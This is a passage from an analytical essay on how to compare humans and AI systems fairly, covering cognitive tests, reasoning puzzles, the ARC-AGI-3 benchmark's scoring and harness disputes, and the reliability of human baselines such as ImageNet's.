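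A second network, which could only examine small patches of the picture, reached nearly 90% on the original task. The loose lines that served as distractors were all fairly long, so a short line with a free end meant that the main shape was open. The network had found this clue, which can be used without seeing the whole shape. The first network probably relied on something else.

Funke and colleagues also supplied Firestone's main example for his guideline that each side should get a suitable version of the task. Ullman and colleagues had cropped photographs until people could no longer recognise the object. Human recognition dropped by an average of 71 percentage points between the smallest recognisable crop and a slightly reduced one. For the machines they tested, recognition dropped by only 14 points on the same crops, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision relied on features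 the machines did not use.

But the crops marked the point where people failed. When Funke and colleagues searched for the smallest crops that a network could recognise, its confidence in the right answer fell by 99 points. The search looked for the place where confidence fell below 50%, so some drop was inevitable, but a network that lost confidence gradually might have gone only from 55% to 45%. The network therefore had a sharp limit, as people did, although it needed different parts of a picture.

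Firestone also wanted an example of a machine failure that would remain after every fair adjustment, as the chimpanzee's had. He chose the task of judging whether two shapes are the same or different. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best of nine networks was still performing at chance after a million. People and networks had the same answer options, and blurry human vision could not explain why people did better.

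Funke and colleagues then trained a larger standard network on 28,000 examples, and it solved all the same-or-different problems with high accuracy. Firestone mentioned this result in a footnote but called the method inefficient. Funke and colleagues dispute that complaint because people have a lifetime of visual experience, so we don't know how many examples an untrained human visual system would need. Their network had also learned from ordinary photographs beforehand, and when trained on only 1,000 examples, it still did worse on these problems than on problems about position. Networks of this kind can therefore learn to tell same from different. Whether they learn it less efficiently than people depends on how to count human experience, which is also the main difficulty with Chollet's formula.

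### Nested sentences

Machines first failed and later passed a similar test from language research. The test uses sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", in which *holds* has to agree with *man*, and *are* with *keys*. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of the language model GPT-2 on such sentences by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the right and wrong forms of the verb.

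The models made almost no errors on the inner verb when the sentence left out "near the cabinet". With the phrase included, they did worse than chance when a singular noun stood between two plural ones, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets". People had done better than chance on similar sentences in an earlier experiment, but those sentences were in Italian rather than English.

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes how Lampinen corrected the larger mismatch discussed earlier, that people had received instructions and practice while the models had received neither. Lampinen tested two versions of the model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). When he put two example sentences in the prompt, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and the larger one beat them on almost all the sentence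 types. With eight examples, both models improved significantly.

Chinchilla was also larger than GPT-2, so the examples may not explain the whole difference between the two studies. The gain from two examples to eight is better evidence of their effect because it comes from the same models.

*Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2024) offers a sensible rule for judging whether it is fair to give models examples that could teach them the task. If people need instructions to do well, models should receive them too, but if people do well without practice, a model must also do well without it to count as human-level. People had practice here, and Lampinen's reanalysis of the earlier data suggests that they may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. Two examples also contained less information than the human instructions.

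Machines still had an advantage that Lampinen's correction did not remove. Lappin cites Oh and Linzen's argument that language models now surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to large amounts of earlier text. People lose track of the first noun while they deal with the others. If the test is meant to measure grammar, letting people reread the sentence before choosing the verb might make it fairer.

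### Demands that hide what small models can do

Instructions help people understand a task, but they can make it harder for a small language model. A researcher who asks "Which sentence is better English, 1 or 2?" is testing the model's grammar and also its ability to interpret the question and answer with a number. The researcher can instead skip the question and compare the probabilities that the model gives to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

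Hu and Frank compared easy and demanding ways of testing the same ability in 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For grammar and word prediction, they compared an explicit question with a direct reading of the model's probabilities. For number analogies and trick questions, they compared a free answer with a choice between given answers. In one trick question, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting price for the coat is $3, but the right answer is $1.50.

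For every area except word prediction, they measured the effect of the extra demand as a difference in log odds:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the share of correct answers on the easier test and p₂ the share on the demanding one. In an invented example, a small model that scores 60% and 20% has a gap of about 1.8, while a large model that scores 90% and 80% has a gap of about 0.8.

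The gap generally shrank as models grew, and the pattern was statistically significant in every area except the trick questions. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training. For both abilities they measured, the model succeeded earlier on the easier test. A researcher who uses only the demanding test could therefore conclude that an ability appears suddenly in large models, even though smaller ones already have some of it.

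Part of the gap could come from guessing. A model that only guesses will get some multiple-choice questions right but almost no free answers, which produces a large gap even if the model has no hidden ability. This affects the results for analogies and trick questions. Word prediction gives the strongest support for Hu and Frank's conclusion, because lucky guesses can't affect its measure and the pattern was clear. The grammar test also avoids the problem, since guessing scores 50% either way, but its result was only just significant.

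Multiple choice isn't always easier. Hu and Frank cite a study by West and colleagues in which models did better when they wrote their own answers, perhaps because the researchers had deliberately made the wrong options tempting. That fits Dujmović's experience with the volcano.

### Counting in a shuffled alphabet

The dispute over letter puzzles was about whether models failed with a shuffled alphabet because they could not reason by analogy or only because they could not count. In the ordinary version, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ.

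If the alphabet begins Q, M, X, B, T, L, and QMX changes to QMT, then MXB should change to MXL. The rule is the same as with the ordinary alphabet, but nobody can apply it by habit. With alphabets like this, the models' scores fell much more than people's. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models had only learned familiar sequences from their training text.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who attributed failures on the shuffled puzzles to difficulty with counting, let GPT-4 write and run code. With code, it solved the puzzles about as well as people did. The code could count positions, but the model still had to work out the rule and express it as a program. The test therefore still measured mostly the target ability, as a planning test would if it allowed a calculator.

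The reply is convincing about analogy in GPT-4, but Lewis and Mitchell were right that the model's unaided performance was fragile. It needed code to count three letters along a printed line, a skill most six-year-olds have. Since people could look back at the alphabet, a further experiment could show it to them once and then take it away. If their scores also collapsed, they had been relying on the printed alphabet as GPT-4 relied on code.

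### Puzzles with too many moves

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 discs need 127 and 10 discs need 1,023. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

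Critics, including Alex Lawsen in his reply *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models had to list every move within a limited output length. Some models wrote that they were stopping because the list would be too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, models could write one.

The output limit can't explain every failure. If a move takes about ten tokens, a 10-disc puzzle needs roughly 10,000 of the 64,000 available tokens, and solutions don't exceed the limit until about 13 discs. Models failed on smaller puzzles than that. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left.

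But a solver's score can collapse even if its reasoning doesn't get worse. Suppose a solver makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time and any mistake counts as failure. It will solve 88% of the 7-disc puzzles (0.999^127), 36% of those with 10 discs and less than 2% of those with 12. A person who had to dictate the 1,023 moves of a 10-disc puzzle would also make a mistake eventually, but the Apple study did not test people.

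The Apple researchers reported that giving the models the solution method hardly helped, which they considered a further weakness. The result also suggests that much of the difficulty was in carrying out a plan rather than finding one. Long, accurate execution is an auxiliary demand in a test of planning, but it is what a test of reliably following a procedure is meant to measure. That reliability matters to anyone who wants a machine to work unattended.

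In another puzzle, pairs of people had to cross a river under rules about who could be left with whom. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the study still marked the models wrong for not finding one. That mistake doesn't excuse the failures on three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

Later work settled part of the dispute. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that models could solve river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs. Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system had solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

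Their harness prompted a small language model for one move at a time and used repeated votes to catch errors. It also gave the model the rule for choosing the next move, so the result isn't evidence that the model can plan. The result does show that a limit on reliable execution can come from how researchers use a model, and that a better harness can remove it.

### Removing what people know about games

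Most of these adjustments help the machine. Dubey and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, instead removed an advantage that people have. They built a simple game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door. Newcomers understand most of it at a glance, because they already know that ladders are for climbing and spikes are dangerous. The researchers then redrew the game to give fewer of these clues, but kept the rules and layout the same.

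People took about two minutes to finish the original game, but more than 20 with the clues removed. Recognising particular things, such as a ladder, mattered less than seeing that the scene contained separate objects and that similar-looking ones behaved alike. Removing the clues affected a program that learned by trial and error much less, because it had no prior knowledge of things like ladders.

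This experiment works like the tests that delay a machine's commands, except that it measures a human advantage. It suggests that much of people's speed in new games comes from knowledge they already have. That helps anyone comparing learning ability under Chollet's definition. But the altered game wasn't neutral, because people had to suppress habits that the program never had. A plain patch of colour where they expected a floor may have confused them more than it did a system with no expectations.

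The original two-minute win was also fair, because using old knowledge in a new situation is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. The comparison has changed since 2018, because language models learn from descriptions of ladders, keys and doors. Removing familiar objects from a game today could take an advantage away from both people and models.

### Whether both sides still do the same task

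After enough adjustments, a person and a machine may no longer be doing the same task. Funke's network and Ullman's participants looked at different crops, so comparing their scores would be meaningless, but researchers can still compare how abruptly each fails. Matched versions of a task often support a claim that people and machines share a pattern, even when they cannot support a ranking.

There is also no natural point at which to stop adjusting a test. Firestone admitted that even the chimpanzee might learn a language under some more accommodating test, but he answered that each fair test a subject fails leaves fewer excuses. This is reasonable, but a remaining excuse can soon turn out to be right, as it did with the same-or-different networks, which were too small.

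The danger is greatest when researchers can choose adjustments after seeing the results. They can keep changing the answer options until people and machines look alike, or until they look different, depending on which result they want. Justifying and reporting every difference in conditions, as Ivanova advises, makes this easier to detect, and fixing the adjustments in advance would help prevent it.

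Researchers can also check whether an adjusted test still measures the intended ability by increasing only the demand on that ability. More complicated rules should make the letter puzzles harder even for a model that can run code. If the model's score stays the same however complicated the rules become, the puzzles might be too easy, or the model might have found a shortcut. If its score changes only with the length of the alphabet, the test is still measuring counting. People who can see the alphabet should also become slower or less accurate when the rules get harder. If they don't, the test is a poor measure of their reasoning too.

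## ARC-AGI-3, a test designed for human comparison

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded in 2024, designs its tests for both humans and AI systems from the start, whereas researchers often adapt a test made for one to the other. Chollet built the original collection of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but needs longer chains of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds to solve an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

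Language models now score over 90% on both collections. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on its third test, the foundation argues that practice explains part of this success. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its answers automatically and train it on the correct solutions. As evidence, the foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think named the right colours while solving a puzzle, though the prompt contained only numbers and did not say which colour each one stood for. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training, whereas most people who take the test have never seen such a puzzle.

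ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small computer games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Anyone can play 25 of them. The foundation uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its own competition.

### What the designers removed and kept

The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures such as keys and flowers. They also avoid cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go", and resemblances to existing games. Each game has a four-character code for a name because a descriptive title might give away the goal. Players get no instructions, but the easy first level serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned.

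The designers also removed the need for quick reactions, which caused much argument over Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Nothing in the game changes until the player acts. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell.

ARC-AGI-3 draws on a small set of ideas that people acquire early in life. Objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. A player has to use these ideas to explore the game, work out its rules, decide what the goal is and plan how to reach it, which are the four abilities the test is meant to measure.

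Leaving out keys and ladders affects both people and language models, but the remaining physics may still favour people, who have watched things fall and bounce all their lives.

### The human study

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. (The technical report counts 486 people, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.) Each person had a 90-minute session and one attempt at each game. They did not know that the games were related to AI. ARC Prize paid them about $130, plus $5 for every game they finished. Staff asked players to stop after 20 minutes on one game and ended the attempt after 30.

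This baseline is better than most because it uses only first attempts. On a second attempt, a player already knows the game's rules, so the number of moves no longer measures how quickly they learn.

Some of the foundation's choices probably made people look slightly better than they were. It left out the sessions of participants who skipped quickly from game to game, apparently to collect $5 for the easy ones. It also ignored any play of 30 actions or fewer, which removed people who gave up almost at once. These exclusions make sense if the aim is to find out what people can do when they try. The pay may have made people look worse, because it rewarded them for finishing a game regardless of how many moves they took, while the score measures how few moves they needed.

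### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize's main claim about people is that they can solve 100% of the games. About ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. It revised or dropped the others. The 100% figure therefore follows from how the foundation chose the games and doesn't measure how well a typical person plays. If each of ten players had only a 20% chance of finishing a game, there would still be a 62% chance that at least two would finish it.

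The results for the 25 public games are more informative about individuals. People finished the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. The game lp85 accounts for 54 of the plays but doesn't distort the overall rate much, since weighting all 25 games equally gives 45%.

Some of those who failed had understood most of the game. At least 10 of the 14 people who played bp35 completed six or more of its nine levels. In sp80, 2 of 12 people finished, and 7 completed no more than two of the six levels. The time limit does not explain most failures, because the median unsuccessful attempt in the whole study lasted 5.9 minutes and the median successful one lasted 8.1. Many people apparently gave up on a game, perhaps because $5 seemed easier to earn on the next one.

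ARC-AGI-2 raises the same dispute about what a human score of "100%" means. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two people solved each puzzle, but between two and ten people tried each one. Everyone who tried a given puzzle may have solved it, or as many as eight out of ten may have failed. ARC Prize can fairly use the figure to show that the puzzles can be solved without special training, so a machine's failure can't be blamed on an impossible puzzle. But the figure combines the successes of different people, so a machine that scored 70% might still have beaten most of them individually.

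The difference between individual and combined scores hardly mattered for ARC-AGI-1, because the two people who tested its private puzzles scored 97% and 98% separately and 100% together. It matters much more for ARC-AGI-3, where fewer than half of the public plays reached the end.

### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 measures *action efficiency*, which is how few moves a test-taker needs compared with a human reference player. If the reference player needed *h* actions for a level and the machine needed *a*, the machine's score for that level is

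S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

A machine that finishes a level in as many actions as the reference player scores 100%. It scores 25% if it uses twice as many actions, 1% if it uses ten times as many, and nothing if it does not finish the level. ARC Prize squares the ratio of the reference player's actions to the machine's because it thinks half credit would be too generous to a machine that needs twice as many actions. Squaring also discourages blind trial and error. In a 2025 preview competition, the two leading entries mostly tried as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination.

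Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. The score for a game with *n* levels, of which the machine finishes the first *k*, is

E = min(1 + 2 + … + k, 1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The total score is the average over all games. ARC Prize's examples have five levels, although the public games have six to ten. Suppose a machine matches the reference player on the first three of five levels, uses twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for that game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. Without finishing the fifth level, it could not have scored more than 10/15, or 67%, even with perfect play on the first four.

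The technical report gives the formula for the level score differently, as min(1.15, h/a)². That would allow a level to earn up to 1.15², or 132%, but the report's text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize confirms in its official documentation that the maximum is 115%. A machine reaches it by using about 7% fewer actions than the reference player.

The cap matters because a surplus on one level can make up for a poor result on another. An AI that earns the maximum on the first four of five levels can use 20% more actions than the reference player on the fifth and still score 100% for the game. It could use 68% more under the formula in the report. ARC Prize writes that a score of 100% means the AI was at least as efficient as the human baseline on every level, but that isn't strictly true under either version of the formula.

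### From the second-best player to the median

At first, the reference player for each level was the second-best person. In April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median player because it had found a level in which an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the minimum number of moves. Under the original, stricter baseline, one piece of bad luck could dominate the score. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, because a player who was excellent on every level but one could not score 100% overall.

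These changes added about half a percentage point to the scores of both people and machines. That is small on a scale of 100, but about equal to the best model's entire score at launch, which was 0.5%.

The word "median" can also mislead, because ARC Prize ranks only the people who finished the level. If the number of finishers is even, it uses the slower of the middle two. With two or three finishers, the median is therefore the second-best player, as under the old rule. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished the whole game. If ARC Prize calculated the baselines from those plays, switching to the median did not change the baseline for the last and most heavily weighted level of these games.

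The baseline therefore represents a typical successful player rather than a typical participant. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average human tester would score 48%. By that estimate, a machine that scored 60% would beat the average tester, even though charts often label 100% as "human".

### Free thinking and a limit on moves

Only moves count towards the score. A model can write thousands of words of reasoning before it makes a move. A person can also stop and think, but only for 20 or 30 minutes in total. ARC Prize wanted a single measure that works for both brains and computers, and it argues that making fewer moves also reduces exposure to danger when mistakes have serious consequences. The disadvantage is that a machine gets the same score whether it finds a good move immediately or only after enormous calculation.

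ARC Prize therefore publishes the cost of each run beside its score. One of the best runs, discussed below, cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $340 per game. People in the study received less than $20 for each game they tried, assuming the foundation's figure of about nine games per session. This cost comparison matters for the job question but does not affect the score.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model, but not a person, once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The model then scores zero on that level and can't try the later ones, even if it might have played them well. ARC Prize calls the effect on scores negligible. That is true of the level itself, because a model that finished it after passing the limit would have earned less than 4%.

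This limit makes very low scores easier to interpret. A model that finished every level within the limit would score at least 4%, however inefficiently it played. A score below 1% therefore means that the model failed to finish most of the test, not just that it was slow.

### From under 1% to 38%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, all the leading models scored below 1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later.

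OpenAI was puzzled that Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

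A picture of the game has 4,096 cells, and each cell takes at least one character, so the record could hold at most 42 pictures. People need about 50 actions for one level of the public game vc33, so the model could lose access to the beginning of a level before reaching the end.

OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning from one move to the next and, instead of deleting old material, summarised it, a method called *compaction*. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI did not report a separate score for each change, so their individual effects are unknown. But both runs used the same model and games, so the improvement is good evidence that the official harness had produced a handicapped baseline for the machine.

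It is weaker evidence that Sol was better than Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol played the public games and Opus 5 the semi-private ones. It is unclear which set is easier. The technical report describes the public games as easier for both people and machines, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. In the official harness, Sol did better on the public games. This uncertainty also affects the human results, because the published completion rates cover only the public set.

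### Two scores for the same model

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The *standard harness* gives all models the same minimal interface and lets each one carry forward notes it selects. The *provider's harness* (ARC Prize calls it a "Provider Adapter") uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long histories. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports the results for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

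| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, for $48,090 | 98.4%, for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, for $37,317 | 98.4%, for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |

Raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 24 points to its score in the standard harness but almost nothing in the provider's harness, where it had hardly any room to improve. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness even with reasoning effort set to none.

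A likely explanation is that in the standard harness Astra spent much of its reasoning rediscovering what it had already worked out. The costs fit this explanation, and so do the runs in which Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses. In those runs, the provider's harness used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. Differences of about a point within a column mean little, because ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once.

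On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median human who finished the level. In that sense, it was superhuman at learning unfamiliar games. The result doesn't show that it thought faster or more cheaply, or that it would learn other kinds of skill as efficiently. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many people compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, including TNW, by its own admission. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

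### The latest results

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the verified scores up to 20 November 2026. GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. The list does not name the harness used. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results with both the standard harness and the provider's harness, and the listed scores for GPT-6.2 and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, match those with the provider's harness. The table is based on the assumption that the listed score for Fable 5.2 also comes from the provider's harness.

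| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The order of the models depends on the harness. The standard harness still separates them clearly, with Fable 5.2 leading by 11 points. Fable 5.2 comes third with the provider's harness, but there all four models score so close to the maximum that their order means little.

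### The case against task-specific harnesses

A harness can contain a lot of human intelligence. To show this, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on all the public games just by replaying human moves. A less extreme harness might tell the model which strategies work on such games, or supply tools that its designer chose after playing them. ARC Prize objects that the score would then partly measure the designer's intelligence. It wants to treat a model like a person who arrives at the testing centre unprepared, and it argues that a truly general system would not need anyone to prepare it for a new task.

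Researchers developed harnesses using only three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested them on the rest. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On the game bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that success with such a harness does not carry over to unfamiliar games.

These two examples support a weaker conclusion, because neither game was among the three the researchers had used. The harness worked extremely well on one new game and not at all on another. It also contained no solution to tr87. According to the technical report, it let the model write programs to search and transform the record of its earlier moves, an ability that is useful for many tasks.

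Later harnesses worked on nearly all the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan. The 99% is somewhat inflated, because when a game scored below 80, they replayed it with a second model and kept the better result. The public games were also available while they were developing the harness, so the result does not answer ARC Prize's worry about unfamiliar games.

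Even with special harnesses banned, a developer could prepare a model for the test by training it on thousands of imitation games. ARC Prize counts this as overfitting too, but it is much harder for outsiders to detect than a harness full of hints. The private games differ from the public ones partly to make such training less useful. The models that scored close to 100% were released more than five months after the test, and readers cannot tell from the published scores what those models had been trained on.

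### Memory as a harness people always have

The main reply to ARC Prize is that human memory already serves as a harness. A player remembers why they pressed the last key and what happened three levels ago, and nobody counts this as outside help. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only brief notes to go on would also do badly at these games.

Chollet accepted part of this argument in July 2026. According to The Decoder, he rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allows general settings that a developer offers to all its customers. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if developers use different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's testing policy now allows both kinds of result and describes the two harnesses as ways to answer different questions.

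A comparison can be fair between models without being fair between models and people. The standard harness is the natural choice for ranking models because it gives them all the same interface. But OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes it may hurt them more than other models. The provider's harness is better for a comparison with people, because the human players kept their memories and the harness's features contain no knowledge of the games. Astra's 99.9% score with that harness is therefore a fairer comparison with the people in the study than its 62.7% score with the standard one.

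ARC Prize could answer that deciding what to remember is part of learning a new game. A model can still write notes under the standard harness, and a model that writes better notes deserves a better score. That is a reasonable thing to test, but people did not have to pass the same test, because they could rely on memories they had never written down. A harness that uses compaction may do some of the work the test is meant to measure, since a good summary has to pick out what matters in a long game. If the model writes the summary itself, though, this is no different from a person taking notes.

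### Number grids and images

ARC Prize gave people and models the same information in different forms. A person sees a game as a coloured picture and recognises walls, paths and objects almost at once. According to OpenAI, the models received each frame as text. A model reading 4,096 numbers has to work out which cells touch before it can identify a row of them as a wall.

ARC Prize argues that this did not hold the models back, since Opus 4.6 could nearly master tr87 with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model process the numbers with programs, which may have made up for its weak visual perception. The result shows that the numbers contain everything a player needs, but it does not show that a model can easily read them without help.

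Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, tested how the input format affects play. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of the public game ls20, which people finish in about ten actions. When it received the level as numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and 12 with a picture and a description of the terrain. When it could also write programs to search for a route, it needed six.

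The difference between the results with numbers and with a picture is large, but it comes from one trial of each format, on one level, with one model. Banwait does not explain why a single trial has a range of results. The model might have done much better or worse on a second attempt. The trials also used the first level of a game, which is meant to be easy.

Banwait's other experiment used a harder level of the same game, where pictures alone were not enough. The model used up all its moves on objects that did nothing. After receiving a briefing that explained what each object did and how the level worked, it finished in six moves. Banwait concludes that the model could plan all along and had only misperceived the game. But working out what the objects do is one of the things ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test, and the briefing did that for the model, whereas the pictures only gave it what a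 human gets from ordinary eyesight.

Better models seem to need less help with the format. OpenAI changed only Sol's memory, still giving it the games as text, and the score nearly tripled. ARC Prize describes the provider's harness only in terms of memory, so Astra apparently reached 99.9% without a change in how it was shown the games. The number grids may have contributed to the very low scores of March 2026, but they did not make high scores impossible.

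A proper test would give the same model either pictures or numbers, with or without its earlier reasoning, and repeat all four combinations many times on games it had not seen. Researchers could also give some people the grids of numbers. Someone who had to find a path through 4,096 digits would probably need far more than ten moves because the format is hard to read, even if they were good at planning.

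## Reviews of how human baselines are collected

ARC Prize tested hundreds of people on its games, but critics could still dispute what "human" meant on its charts. Many better-known baselines come from far fewer people, sometimes only one. Several reviews have examined who these people were, what conditions they worked under, and whether testing other people would have changed the result.

### Which human

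Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Suppose also that trained people each have a 75% chance of getting a question right and make their mistakes independently.

| Human reference | Score | The model's 80% is |
|---|---|---|
| Average untrained person | 60% | Superhuman |
| Average trained person | 75% | Superhuman |
| Best of ten trained people | About 82% | Subhuman |
| Average expert | 85% | Subhuman |
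| Majority vote of five trained people | About 90% | Subhuman |

The vote does well because it fails only when at least three of the five are wrong about the same question. In practice it would help less, since people tend to be misled by the same questions. A team that talks could do better than a vote if one member can explain the right answer, or worse if a confident member is wrong.

The ten trained people are equally good, so the best scorer, at 82%, beats the others only by luck. On 100 new questions, the same person would probably score about 75%. Anyone who uses a panel's best member as the baseline should therefore test that person again.

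The right human baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. Comparing a machine with the average of ordinary adults shows whether it has an ability that most people have. An employer who would otherwise hire a team should compare the machine with a team. If five people's answers are combined by vote, it seems fair to combine five of the model's answers the same way.

Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, points out that the humans measured in a comparison are often not the kind people imagine. In a study of 195 medical questions from the forum Reddit, raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians' answers. When Collins downloaded the data, he found that the physicians' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211. One physician told a worried user to "stop googling". Collins concludes that AI doesn't always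 have to be great to be better than real people, as opposed to the ideal doctor we imagine. That is a useful warning, but a quick forum reply is a poor sample of what the same physician would say to a patient in a clinic.

### ImageNet and a baseline of one person

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. In its best-known contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each picture and made an error only if all five were wrong. For years, researchers compared programs with a human error rate of 5.1%, which came from a single person.

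*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports how two people and GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, performed on the same pictures.

| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures | 500 | 100 |
| Test pictures | 1,500 | 258 |
| Human error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's error on the same pictures | 6.8% | 5.8% |

GoogLeNet did worse than one annotator and much better than the other. The better annotator had practised on five times as many pictures as the other, which may explain part of the difference between them, but two people are too few to separate the effect of practice from that of talent.

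*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with an error rate of 4.94% and called it the first published case of a program surpassing people on this task. The lead of 0.16 percentage points amounts to about two pictures in 1,500, while chance variation in which pictures were chosen is enough to give the human figure a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way. The paper also warned that its result did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

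The errors are more informative than the lead. People mainly failed to tell similar categories apart, such as the 120 breeds of dog, or did not realise that the right category was on the list. Remembering a list of 1,000 categories is an auxiliary demand if the test is meant to measure vision. The organisers reduced this demand by showing 13 example pictures beside each category and letting the annotators practise. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* quotes them as saying they relied on "expert annotators" who had learned to recognise many of the categories. So 5.1% is the error rate of a trained person with a visual aid, and an ordinary visitor to the website would probably have done much worse.

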